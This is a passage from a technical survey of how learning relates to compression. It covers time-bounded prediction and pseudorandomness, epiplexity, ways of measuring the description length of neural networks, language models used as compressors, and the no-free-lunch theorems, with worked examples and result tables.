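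In the example, the true distribution has an entropy of 256 bits, while the uniform model takes a million bits to encode the data, which is 999,744 more. No efficient model does noticeably better, so the uniform model is the right one for a fast learner, even though it contains nothing of the algorithm that produced the data.

Fortnow treats this as a small example of machine learning in general. Outcomes in the world might come from a fast program with access to random bits, but calculating their probabilities, as a predictor must, can be much harder than producing them. Suppose a source draws a random $x$ and prints $f(x)$ followed by $x$, where $f$ is now a one-way function. Producing this string is easy, but to give the right probabilities for $x$ after reading $f(x)$, a predictor would have to invert $f$. A learner restricted to distributions she can compute must therefore treat part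 of what happens as random, even if it isn't. Fortnow compares this with Laplace's view that we resort to probability because we can't know all the causes of events.

Neural networks fit the theorem's conditions reasonably well. They calculate the probability of each next symbol, they never assign a probability of exactly zero, and Fortnow treats their weights as fixed advice that a circuit receives in advance. A network has only about a hundred layers, but it can do longer computations by writing out intermediate steps or running code. However, extending the theorem from generators to "complex behaviour" in general is an analogy. The theorem covers sources usable for cryptography, and we have no proof that the causes of language or weather are as hard to infer.

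The theorem also averages over seeds. For any particular seed, a fast and perfect predictor exists, which is the generator with that seed written into it. Fortnow gives a similar example with a cipher that has a fixed key. Suppose each example is a 128-bit encrypted block followed by the original, a random 128-bit block. A network whose weights contained the key would lose 128 bits on the first block of each pair and nothing on the second. A network without the key would lose about 256 bits per pair. The network with the key is small and fast, but a learner that could find it from examples would have broken the cipher. So the best model that runs fast differs from the best model that a fast learner can find, and Fortnow leaves the gap between them to future work.

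If a network trained on pseudorandom bits from a secret seed settles on probabilities of 1/2, that is not evidence about whether networks learn algorithms. The same reasoning does not cover the digits of pi, which have no secret seed and can be computed by fast programs given in textbooks on numerical methods. Experimenters who test whether a language model infers programs have to choose programs that it could have found with the computing time it had.

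### When fast Solomonoff prediction is possible

Sequence extrapolation, defined in the first section, requires a fast learner to do what Solomonoff induction does for all programs that are short and fast. If one-way functions exist, this is impossible, because a pseudorandom generator with its seed written in is a short, fast program, and the learner would have to predict its output.

Goldberg and colleagues survey meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to determine how complex something is. Its standard problem, MINKT, is to decide whether some program of at most $s$ bits prints a given string $x$ within $t$ steps. An efficient method for solving MINKT would break every pseudo-random generator. For example, we could use it to check whether a program of at most 10,000 bits can print a given million-bit string within a billion steps. The answer would be yes for the generator's output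 (if its code fits into that length) and almost certainly no for coin flips.

Detecting short programs also helps with prediction, though this is less obvious because the detector returns only yes or no and never reveals the program. Suppose it returns yes for every 1,000-bit string that a certain program prints and for 1% of random strings of that length. If the first $i$ bits of a string come from the program and the rest are random, the rate of yes answers climbs from 1% to 100% as $i$ goes from 0 to 1,000, so each additional bit from the program raises the rate by 0.099 percentage points on average. To predict the next bit, we guess it at random, fill the rest of the string with random bits, and run the detector. We keep the guess if the result is yes and switch it if the result is no. At an average position, this prediction is right 50.099% of the time. The advantage is tiny, and much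 of the work in the field goes into turning detectors into accurate learners.

Shuichi Hirahara and Mikito Nanashima showed in 2023 that if one-way functions don't exist, efficient learners can learn certain distributions well. Fortnow notes that their result covers only distributions with a relatively small initial state, so not everything would be predictable even without cryptography.

Goldberg and colleagues explain why the classical theory doesn't carry over directly to learners with limited time. One of its basic facts is symmetry of information, which means that describing $x$ and then $y$ with the help of $x$ takes about as many bits as describing them in the other order. With a time limit, this doesn't hold in general. If two large primes are followed by their product, the product adds very few bits to the description, because multiplying is fast. If the product comes first, a time-limited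 learner needs bits for its digits and then more bits for the primes, since she can't factor the product quickly.

Nobody knows which of the two cases holds. The negative result also applies only to learners that must work for *all* short, fast programs. Goldberg and colleagues point out that narrower learning tasks are more likely to have efficient algorithms, and learning from ordinary text may well be such a task.

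### Epiplexity

None of these results measures how much structure a bounded learner *can* get out of data. Sophistication is defined for unlimited computing time. It is uninformative under a time limit, because a universal interpreter that halts at the limit is total and so qualifies as the model for every string.

Marc Finzi, Shikai Qiu and colleagues proposed a replacement in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They consider programs that can both calculate the probability of any string and draw random samples within $T$ steps. Among these, $P^*$ is the one with the shortest two-part code for a random source $X$:

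$$P^* = \arg\min_P \left\{\, l(P) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\right] \right\}.$$

The first part, $l(P^*)$, is the source's epiplexity, and the second is its time-bounded entropy. Coin flips have low epiplexity and high entropy, and so does the output of the generator with a fresh seed. If no efficient test can tell that output from coin flips with an advantage of more than $\varepsilon$, the output's time-bounded entropy is at least $n - 2 - n\varepsilon$, which is nearly the full million bits, and its epiplexity is at most $n\varepsilon$ plus a constant.

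Like Kt, the definition doesn't count the computation needed to find the program. If the data depended on a fixed secret key, $P^*$ would contain the key, although no efficient learner could discover it. The paper's estimates avoid this by using neural networks and counting the computation used to train them. The simplest estimate adds up how far the log loss on each new piece of training data exceeds the final loss. A network that keeps improving for a long time has taken in a lot of information.

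**Cellular automata.** An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed eight-entry table, called the rule, determines each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours. The programs for rules 15, 30 and 54 differ only in this table. Finzi and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of network behind language models, to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the patterns repeat, and the networks soon predicted them perfectly, so entropy and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 the loss didn't change, which gives maximal entropy and no epiplexity. Under rule 54 the loss fell slowly throughout training.

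**Hidden causes.** In another experiment the networks had to predict a row of 32 cells after four steps of rule 30, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. The loss eventually reached the theoretical minimum of one bit per hidden cell, but the computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. We would expect this if the networks tried every combination of values (32 for five cells) and dropped those that the visible output contradicted. The measured epiplexity also rose. The program that generated the data contains no such elimination procedure, because it starts with every cell known.

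A learner with more computation can end up with a simpler model. For rule 54 over 64 steps, the researchers compared networks that predicted the last row directly with networks that first wrote out every fourth row. With little computation, the direct networks had the shorter two-part code, and their epiplexity grew with the budget. Above a certain budget, the step-by-step networks had the shorter code and the epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because these networks had learned the rule itself and applied it. The researchers inferred this from code lengths and didn't examine the networks' internals. Below that budget, a learner predicts better with a longer model that tracks moving patterns and their collisions than by looking for the simple rule.

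The rules of chess take a few hundred bytes, and a short program that examines every line of play would play perfectly but take exponential time. AlphaZero, which learned chess from its rules by playing against itself, instead uses a network with tens of millions of parameters.

The order of the data matters too. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with either the moves before the final position or the final position before the moves. The second order is harder, as with the primes, and gave higher entropy and epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, networks trained on either order solved chess puzzles about equally well, but those trained on the harder order were clearly better at judging who was ahead. This is some evidence that structure learned from one task helps with another, though Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee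 this.

On 5 billion symbols each of web text, chess games and small images, text had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest, with over 99% of the images' information counting as random. For larger amounts of data, the paper derives a formula from published curves of how loss falls with network size and training data. With enough computation, the epiplexity of $N$ symbols approaches

$$\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}\, N_0^{\beta}\, N^{1-\beta},$$

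where $\beta$ and $N_0$ come from the fitted curves. For a trillion symbols of text, with $\beta = 0.285$ and $N_0 = 1.49$ billion, this works out at about 90 billion bits, or 11 gigabytes. For a trillion symbols of 32-by-32 images it is about 5 billion bits.

These figures are much less certain than the theorems. The paper proves only that, assuming one-way functions exist, some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least like $\log n$, which is on the order of 20 bits for a million-bit string. The estimates also depend on how the trained network is encoded. The simple estimate from the loss curve is typically several times larger than a more rigorous one that takes two to ten times as long to compute, although the two mostly rank data sets in the same order. *Compositional Objectives* (2026), which builds on the measure, adds that both estimates take too much computation to use directly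 as a training signal.

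## Measuring the description length of a neural network, 1993 to now

The simplest way to encode a trained network is to write out every weight. A network with a million weights of 32 bits each takes 32 million bits. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and a list of their labels takes only about 166,000 bits. Sending the network so that a receiver can predict the labels would therefore take far more bits than sending the labels directly. Yet such networks also classify new photographs well, which suggests that they have found real regularities and that most of the 32 million bits are unnecessary.

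### Paying only for the precision that matters

Hinton and van Camp's 1993 paper *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* describes a sender who knows the inputs and correct outputs of the training cases and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits the network's weights and then its errors, from which the receiver can reconstruct the correct outputs. If both use a bell curve of fixed width around zero as the code for the weights, the number of bits needed to send a weight grows with its square. Minimising the total length then amounts to weight decay, the common practice of adding a penalty on squared weights to the training error. But this code uses the same fine precision for every weight, even where a rough value would do.

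Their remedy was to send noisy weights. Suppose the agreed code allows 1,024 equally likely values for a weight, so specifying one takes 10 bits, and any of 64 neighbouring values would work equally well. The sender uses six random bits to choose which of the 64 to transmit. Once the receiver has all the outputs, he can run the same training procedure, find the same 64 values, and recover the six bits from the sender's choice. Those bits could have carried another message, so the weight takes a net 4 bits to send. Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, credit this "bits-back" argument to Wallace, who published it in 1990.

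In general, the sender chooses a distribution $Q$ over weights, and the two sides agree on a prior $P$. The total length is

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}\left[-\log p_\theta(\text{labels}\mid\text{inputs})\right],$$

where the first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $\theta$ stands for the weights. This is the variational code. If $P$ is a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.01 costs 6.1 bits. Raising its standard deviation to 0.5 lowers the cost to 0.64 bits. A weight that keeps its prior distribution costs nothing. More noise makes the weights cheaper but the errors more expensive, and training looks for the best trade. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) uses the same code to measure the complexity of probes, which are small classifiers that test what a larger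 network's internal activations reveal.

Hinton and van Camp tested their method on predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 numbers per molecule. The network had 521 weights and only 105 training examples. On 420 other molecules, its squared error was 28.6% of the error from always guessing the average, compared with 31.7% for ordinary weight decay and 96.7% with no noise or penalty. But the shortest total description they found belonged to a useless network that always predicted roughly the average. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for MDL or for their way of describing the weights. They had avoided the useless network only by phasing in the penalty for the weights' description length, starting at 5% of its full value.

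In 1997, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the idea of imprecise weights by searching for flat minima, where the loss stays low when the weights change slightly. The weights at a sharp minimum must be specified more precisely, which takes more bits. Their method did not require explicitly choosing a good prior.

We have to measure flatness over all the weights together. If a network computes $w_1 w_2 x$, the weights (1, 1) and (100, 0.01) give the same function. An error of 0.01 in $w_2$ changes the output by 1% in the first case and by 100% in the second. But an error in $w_1$ can be a hundred times larger in the second case for the same change in output, so the two weights together need about the same number of bits in both cases.

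Weights that must be exact can also have short descriptions. For example, a short program can generate a thousand weights that run 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the network fails when any of them is slightly off. In the same year, Schmidhuber published a probabilistic search for networks with low Kolmogorov complexity. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) call it a notable early work but add that neither it nor related theoretical approaches led directly to a practical objective for training large networks.

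### Sending the training procedure instead of the weights

A prequential code transmits the labels without transmitting the network's weights. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture, a training procedure and a random seed. The sender encodes the first batch of labels with equal probabilities for all classes. Both then train the network on that batch, and the sender encodes the next batch with the trained network's probabilities. They repeat this for each later batch, retraining on everything sent so far.

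Suppose there are 16,000 images in ten classes, and the network improves as follows (the losses are invented):

| Labels | Labels used for training | Loss per label, in bits | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0 | 3.32 | 3,322 |
| 1,001 to 2,000 | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1,000 |
| 2,001 to 4,000 | 2,000 | 0.6 | 1,200 |
| 4,001 to 8,000 | 4,000 | 0.4 | 1,600 |
| 8,001 to 16,000 | 8,000 | 0.3 | 2,400 |

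The code takes 9,522 bits, whereas a code that always gave every possible label equal probability would take 53,151. The calculation doesn't use the number of weights. If the final network, trained on all 16,000 labels, has a loss of 0.2 bits per label on them, someone who already had this network would need only 3,200 bits to recover the labels. We can interpret the difference of 6,322 bits as the information about the labels that the weights contain. The simple estimate of epiplexity uses the same difference.

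*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) compared several codes on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. The lengths below are in thousands of bits. For the two codes that write out weights, the lengths are lower bounds because they leave out the bits needed to encode the labels given the network.

| Code | MNIST | Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy |
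|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal probabilities | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| All weights at 32 bits | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential | 4.1 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 24.1 thousand bits and 95.5% accuracy for the variational code on MNIST, and 61.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10.)

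The result surprised Blier and Ollivier, because variational training minimises its own code length and still compressed far less well. They could not tell whether the optimiser had failed, whether independent bell curves are a poor description of the good weights, or whether even the exact Bayesian code would be long. Changing the width of the prior made little difference.

Networks can also memorise randomly assigned labels. By the counting argument for coin flips, almost no such list of labels has a code noticeably shorter than the uniform one, so perfect accuracy on the training data is weak evidence of compression. When Blier and Ollivier trained a network variationally on random labels, the information in its weights fell to zero and it predicted every class with equal probability.

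A prequential code can be inefficient at first, because a large network may predict worse than chance when it has seen few examples. On CIFAR-10, the best network predicted new labels better than uniform probabilities did after 1,000 images, but it took 5,000 images to make up for the early losses. Switching between models as the data grow reduces these losses.

A network that learns slowly has a long prequential code, even if the rule it finally learns is short. If it guesses at 100,000 yes-or-no labels before it discovers the rule, the code takes roughly 100,000 bits or more, even if a program for the rule would take a few hundred. The prequential length measures how quickly a training procedure learns from data, so it gives only an upper bound on the complexity of what the network has learned.

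### Counting good weights by volume

For a well-behaved statistical model with $d$ parameters, the two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes for $n$ labels all have a length of about

$$nH + \frac{d}{2}\log n,$$

where $H$ is the entropy of a label given its input. For a million weights and the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10, the second term is 7.8 million bits, far more than the 45,300 that Blier and Ollivier measured. The formula assumes, among other things, that different parameters give different distributions. Neural networks violate this, since many changes to the weights leave the output as it was.

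Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory drops this assumption and replaces $d/2$ with a number $\lambda$, the learning coefficient. We can derive it from a two-part code. Suppose the sender and receiver share a long list of random weight settings drawn from the prior. The sender names the first setting whose average loss is within $1/n$ bits of the best possible, which adds about one bit over $n$ labels. If a fraction $V(1/n)$ of all settings is this good, the sender expects to check about $1/V(1/n)$ of them, and naming the position takes about $-\log V(1/n)$ bits. For small $\varepsilon$, $V(\varepsilon)$ shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, so the weights take about $\lambda\log n$ bits.

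For one weight $w$, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a million labels, the cost depends on how the loss rises around its minimum:

- If the excess loss is $w^2$, the weight must lie within 0.001 of zero, which costs 10 bits ($\lambda = 1/2$).
- If it is $w^4$, the weight must lie within about 0.032 of zero, which costs 5 bits ($\lambda = 1/4$).
- If the loss doesn't depend on $w$, the weight costs nothing.

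Two weights that affect the loss only through their product also take few bits to describe. If the excess loss is $(w_1w_2)^2$, either weight can be large as long as the other is close to zero. About 0.8% of all pairs keep the excess loss low enough, so describing the pair takes 7 bits, compared with 20 for two ordinary weights.

This makes the notion of a flat minimum precise and explains how a network with a million weights can have a short description. But $\lambda$ describes only the part of the description length that grows with $n$. If a whole range of weight settings computes a rule exactly, $\lambda$ is zero, and the rule's description length is entirely in the constant that the formula omits. The learning coefficient is therefore a poor substitute for $K$ when a network has learned an exact procedure.

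### Language models as compressors

The difference between predicting data well and finding its shortest description is easy to see in the largest networks. *Language Modeling Is Compression* combines language models with arithmetic coding and compares them with ordinary compressors on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, image patches and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The last column includes the size of the model, at two bytes per weight.

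| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 32.3 |
| LZMA2 | 23.0 | 57.9 | 29.9 | 23.0 |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0 | 215.8 | 228.2 | 17.7 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9 | 53.4 | 23.1 | 1,408.9 |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3 | 48.0 | 21.0 | 14,008.3 |

Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model trained mainly on text, compressed images and speech better than formats designed for them. PNG reduced the images to 58.5% of their original size, and FLAC reduced the speech to 30.3%. The paper's abstract gives even lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% for images and 16.4% for speech. The small transformer had trained only on Wikipedia, and its compressed output was more than twice the size of the original images and recordings.

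Chinchilla's weights take up 140 gigabytes, which is why the last column exceeds 14,000%. At the rates in the table, Chinchilla with its weights counted would beat LZMA2 only on more than about 950 gigabytes of text. Each amount of data has a best model size, beyond which extra weights add more bytes than they save. Ordinary compressors can't shrink the weights much. When the researchers ran gzip on the weights of a 38-million-weight transformer, the file shrank only to 92.2% of its original size. A prequential code would send the training script instead of the weights, but the sender and receiver would both have to train the model as they encode and decode.

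Chinchilla's success at compressing images and sound doesn't show that it found the procedures that generate them. It reads 2,048 bytes at a time, and its compression improves quickly as it reads further into each chunk. The paper takes this as a sign that the model learns some statistics of the data from the context, without changing its weights.

Later researchers used compression to test models and mostly left the weights out of the code length. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) measures how well pretrained models compress outside texts, using their log loss as the code length. A survey in *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) reports that such scores correlate with performance on other tasks and that people also use compression to select training data. These uses assume that the receiver already has the model. They are sensible ways to measure prediction, but they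 don't measure how briefly the model itself can be described.

### Codes that approach Kolmogorov complexity

Each code above can exploit some regularities in the weights and misses others. A network that has found a pattern may therefore still have a long description. Shaw and colleagues asked whether a code for transformers could capture every computable pattern. The ideal length for labels $Y$ given inputs $X$ is

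$$\min_f\,\{K(f) - \log p_f(Y\mid X)\},$$

where $f$ is the function that a network computes and $p_f$ gives its probabilities for the labels. A two-part code is universal if its shortest description is within a constant of this minimum for every dataset.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers and a limited context, so no single transformer can be universal. Shaw and colleagues instead consider a family of increasingly large transformers. They call the family's codes asymptotically optimal if each does as well, up to one fixed constant, as the best program within corresponding limits on time and memory.

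The proof that such codes exist uses ALTA, a compiler that translates symbolic programs into transformer weights. The compiled transformer simulates a universal Turing machine. It reads a program $z$ from extra positions placed before the input, and its other weights act as the interpreter. The prior assigns probability $2^{-|z|}$ to the weight setting for $z$, where $|z|$ is the program's length in bits, and zero to every setting the compiler doesn't produce.

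Nobody could train a network with that prior, since gradual changes to the weights would almost always pass through settings of probability zero. Shaw and colleagues therefore constructed a smoother variational code. Its prior for each group of weights is a mixture of bell curves that adapts during training, as in Hinton and van Camp's peptide experiment. All layers share the same weights. If the transformer has room for a 10,000-bit program and uses one of 200 bits, the unused positions keep their prior distribution and add nothing to the code length, so the total is 200 bits plus a constant.

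They tested the code on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. All the networks below classified the training strings perfectly.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits in the weights | Loss on training labels, in bits | Accuracy outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Log loss only | not measured | 25 | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational code | 2,800,000 | 240 | 60.4% |
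| Built by hand | Variational code | 870 | 0 | 100% |

The network with the shortest description here computes parity at every tested length, whereas the one with the shortest description in 1993 was useless. Its description is over 3,000 times shorter than that of the network training produced. The objective ranks the networks correctly, but the optimiser, starting from random weights, doesn't get close to the best one.

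To find out why, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network to copy its input. The adaptive prior collapsed into a single broad peak, while the hand-built solution had several narrow ones. If all the weights are close to 0 or 1, for example, and the prior has a narrow peak at each value, the sender only has to state which peak a weight belongs to. This takes one bit if both are equally common. With one bell curve of standard deviation 0.5 centred between the two values, stating a weight to within about 0.01 takes 5.6 bits. Random starting weights form no clusters, so a broad peak probably fits them best at first, and after that nothing pushes the weights towards a few exact values. The researchers call the collapse only one possible cause.

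Even with perfect optimisation, the theory guarantees the minimum only up to a constant, which includes the interpreter and may be large compared with a real dataset. Simulating a Turing machine also wastes a transformer's ability to work on many positions at once. Still, Shaw and colleagues showed that combining standard methods comes close to the ideal. If the weights take only a few values, all layers share them, and the sender picks the best length for the program's positions, the description takes at most $|z| + \log R$ bits plus a constant, where $R$ is the memory limit. Without shared layers, the bound grows with the number of layers.

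### Circuits, loops and small weights

The extra bits needed to describe separate layers reflect a general difference between circuits and Turing machines as description languages. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates for inputs of one length, and a signal passes through each gate once. A program can describe any circuit with $s$ gates in roughly $2s\log s$ bits by listing each gate's inputs. A circuit can need a much longer description than an equivalent program, because it can't repeat an instruction and needs separate gates for every step. The standard construction turns $t$ steps of a Turing machine into on the order of $t\log t$ gates.

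For example, a circuit can compute the parity of 1,000 bits with 999 gates that each compare two signals. Specifying a gate's two inputs from among 1,999 signals takes 22 bits, or about 22,000 bits for the whole circuit. A program that reads the string and flips one stored bit at every 1 may take only a few hundred bits, and it works for strings of any length. An ordinary transformer is like the circuit, while one that applies the same layer repeatedly is like the program.

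Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves that with such a loop, small weights correspond to short programs. For every function $f$ that some program computes on all inputs,

$$\min_{\theta}\frac{\|\theta\|_p^p}{\delta^p} \sim \frac{K(f)}{\log K(f)}.$$

The minimum is taken over all looped transformers that compute $f$. The norm $\|\theta\|_p^p$ is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to the power $p$ (for $p = 2$, this is the quantity that weight decay penalises), and $\delta$ is the spacing between allowed weight values. The symbol $\sim$ means that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as $K(f)$ grows.

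The theorem requires weights of fixed precision and limited size, a context that grows by one position per step, and exact intermediate arithmetic. Precision must be fixed because a single weight with unlimited digits could store a whole program.

The proof has two directions.

Every nonzero weight adds at least $\delta^p$ to the norm, so a small norm means few nonzero weights. If there are $N$ of them, we can delete the units they don't reach and list the rest. Each weight's position takes about $\log N$ bits and its value takes a constant number on average, so a program describing the network has about $N\log N$ bits.

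**From a program to weights.** A weight can store information in its position. One nonzero entry in a 1,024 by 1,024 table has $2^{20}$ possible positions, so it stores 20 bits even if its value is always $\delta$. Musat writes an $n$-bit program into the positions of about $n/\log n$ nonzero weights. A small circuit reads the positions one by one, and the rest of the network runs the program. The weights these two parts need become a negligible share of the total as $n$ grows.

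The convergence is slow, at least in this construction. For a million-bit program, $n/\log n$ is about 50,000, but the table in the proof needs about 375,000 nonzero weights. For a trillion-bit program, the table still needs about twice as many weights as $n/\log n$.

Musat also derives a bound on errors. With spacing 1 and a norm of 1,000, a network that fits all its training data has a description of about 10,000 bits, plus a term with an unspecified constant. If we ignore that term, it takes about a million examples to guarantee at most 1% errors on new data from the same source. The bound applies no matter how many zero weights the network has.

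The theorem gives a reason why weight decay might help networks find simple rules. With the right penalty strength, the weights that minimise loss plus penalty give a two-part code that is asymptotically as short as possible. But the right strength depends on the complexity of the task, which nobody knows in advance. The result also concerns the global minimum, and Shaw's parity experiment shows that training can end up far from it. No program can calculate the minimum norm for every function, since that would give a way to approximate $K$. Nor does the result extend to choosing weights at random, because Musat shows that very wide looped networks with independent random weights almost always have either a large norm or no output.

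For networks without loops, Musat cites a 2025 result by Jacot that relates the smallest weight norm to the size of the smallest circuit that approximates a function. This result is closer to ordinary practice, because most trained networks have a fixed number of layers. Since a small circuit is fast to evaluate, small weights in such a network favour functions that need little computation, and a short program with a long running time gets no advantage.

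### Complexity during training

Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025), in *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, tried to track the complexity of a network's weights as it learns. They trained networks whose weights take only two values on shrunken MNIST digits, using five network sizes and 200 copies of each. After every training step, they divided the weight matrices into four-by-four blocks and estimated each distinct block's Kolmogorov complexity from how often small random programs produce it. They then added these estimates together, with repeats of a block adding only the logarithm of their number.

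This measure fell along with the training loss. For networks with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units, its correlation with the loss was 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.69 to 0.74 for the entropy of the same blocks. For the largest networks, with 128 and 64 units, the correlations were closer, at 0.91 for the measure and 0.85 to 0.87 for entropy, because the logarithms of the repeat counts dominate when there are many blocks.

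A high correlation is weak evidence for compression, since any two curves that fall smoothly during training will correlate. The researchers ran a control with random inputs and random labels, where the network could only memorise. The complexity measure still correlated with the loss at 0.72 to 0.77, and entropy correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.76 to 0.80. So the evidence for compression is that the complexity measure correlates with the loss more strongly than entropy does on real digits, but not on random data.

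Even that advantage is hard to interpret. If we reorder the units of a hidden layer along with their connections, the network computes the same function, but the blocks of 16 neighbouring weights change, and so does the measured complexity. A count based on these blocks also can't detect a rule spread across the whole network.

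## Does the world have short descriptions? 1996 to now

A preference for short descriptions helps a learner only if the data have short descriptions. Solomonoff's regret bound of $K(\mu)$ bits, for instance, is useless if the source takes more bits to describe than the data contain. In 1996 David Wolpert proved that no preference helps on average over all possible problems.

### Every learner scores one half

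Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate the theorem with bowls of oatmeal. A learner has to predict whether a bowl will be tasty (1) or not (0) from whether it is hot, whether it is bright and whether it is smelly. There are eight kinds of bowl, so there are $2^8 = 256$ Boolean functions that could give the right answers. Suppose the learner has tried every kind except 110 (hot and bright but not smelly) and 111 (all three), and none was tasty. Four of the 256 functions fit these data, one for each way of labelling the two untried kinds.

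| True function | 110 | 111 | Errors if the learner predicts 0, 0 | Errors if it predicts 0, 1 | Errors if it predicts 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never tasty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Tasty if hot, bright and smelly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tasty if hot, bright and not smelly | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Tasty if hot and bright | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who takes six bad bowls as a reason to expect a seventh does no better than someone who expects the opposite. The same happens whatever the six labels are, so over all 256 functions every learner is wrong on half of the unseen cases. In general,

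$$\mathbb{E}_f\bigl[\text{error of } A \text{ on unseen inputs}\bigr] = \tfrac12$$

for every learning algorithm $A$ and every training set that leaves out some inputs, if the average gives all Boolean functions $f$ equal weight. This is a no-free-lunch theorem. Wolpert's version also covers labels that depend partly on chance.

The theorem also applies to methods for choosing between methods. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data and picks the method that predicts it best. Anti-cross-validation picks the method that predicts it worst. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation on as many functions as it loses to it, if we weight each win by its size.

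### What the uniform average assumes

Choosing uniformly among all Boolean functions means filling in the table of answers with coin flips. A function of 20 yes-or-no inputs has a table of about a million entries. Almost no such table has a program noticeably shorter than the table itself, and the entries a learner has seen carry no information about the others. The uniform average is therefore almost entirely over functions that nobody could learn or compress.

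Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, give the example of a million 1s in a row. Even after seeing them, anyone who considers all binary sequences equally likely must give the next symbol a 50% chance of being 0. Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the uniform distribution over infinite sequences gives probability 1 to the set of sequences that no program can print, so anyone who adopts it is certain in advance that the sequence has no rule.

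Goldblum and colleagues turn the link between learning and compression into a theorem of their own. Take $n$ labels chosen at random from $C$ classes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $p$ has an average log loss on them of at least

$$\log C - \frac{1}{n}\left(K(p) + 2\log K(p) + \log\frac{1}{\delta} + c\right)$$

bits, where $c$ is a constant. If a classifier did better, its program followed by the encoded labels would be a short description of the labels, and random labels almost never have one. For 50,000 labels in ten classes, a classifier with a 10,000-bit program must lose at least 3.12 bits per label, compared with 3.32 for guessing (with $\delta$ at one in a million and the constant ignored). For a million labels it must lose at least 3.31. Unlike Wolpert's theorem, this one covers the training labels as well.

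Wolpert accepts much of this. He writes that the uniform distribution is only a tool in the theorems, not a recommendation. In his account, a learner's success depends on how well its guesses match the problems it meets. When defenders of algorithmic information theory claim to refute him, he replies that they have simply assumed a prior that favours short programs.

In 1996 he had gone further and argued that the uniform distribution is the typical case. If we average over all possible priors, by symmetry every function has the same probability, so all learners again do equally well on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that nobody has justified giving all priors equal weight either, so the same problem arises for the average over priors. They keep a weaker claim that needs no average, which is that for every rule that turns data into conclusions, there is a situation in which it does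 badly and some other rule does well. Putnam's diagonal sequence is such a situation for a computable predictor.

Some non-uniform averages also produce a tie, but they need a strong symmetry. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, gives the exact condition for search problems where every function in a set is equally likely. Rearranging any function's values among its inputs must always produce a function that is also in the set. For example, the four Boolean functions of two variables that equal 1 for exactly one input form such a set, and finding the 1 takes 2.5 tries on average, whatever order we check the inputs in. Igel and Toussaint consider it unlikely that practical problems have this symmetry.

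### How far real data are from coin flips

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* had already called the uniform assumption absurd for the real world. Goldblum and colleagues tested the assumption by compressing real data with bzip2, an ordinary compressor. They reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes and a collection of recorded speech to 8.36 gigabytes, counting the decompression program. They put the chance of compressing random files this far at less than 1 in $10^{1{,}292{,}913{,}987}$ for the reviews and 1 in $10^{47{,}632{,}711{,}550}$ for the speech.

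Unequal letter frequencies alone would rule out uniform sampling, so a comparison with shuffled data is more informative. Random shuffling keeps the frequencies but destroys the order. The shuffled text compressed only to 836.7 megabytes, and the shuffled speech only to 9.69 gigabytes. The order of the symbols therefore makes the compressed text 53% smaller and the compressed speech 14% smaller.

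A supervised learner needs regularity in the *labels*, given the inputs. To test for it, Goldblum and colleagues trained small networks, compressed their weights, and encoded the labels using the networks' probabilities. They added up the lengths of the compressed weights, the encoded labels, and about 2.5 kilobytes of code for the architecture and decoder. They made the classes in the tabular datasets equally large, so that a network couldn't save bits just by giving a more common class a higher probability. For most of these datasets, and for the photographs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the total was well below the length of a code that treats all labels as equally likely.

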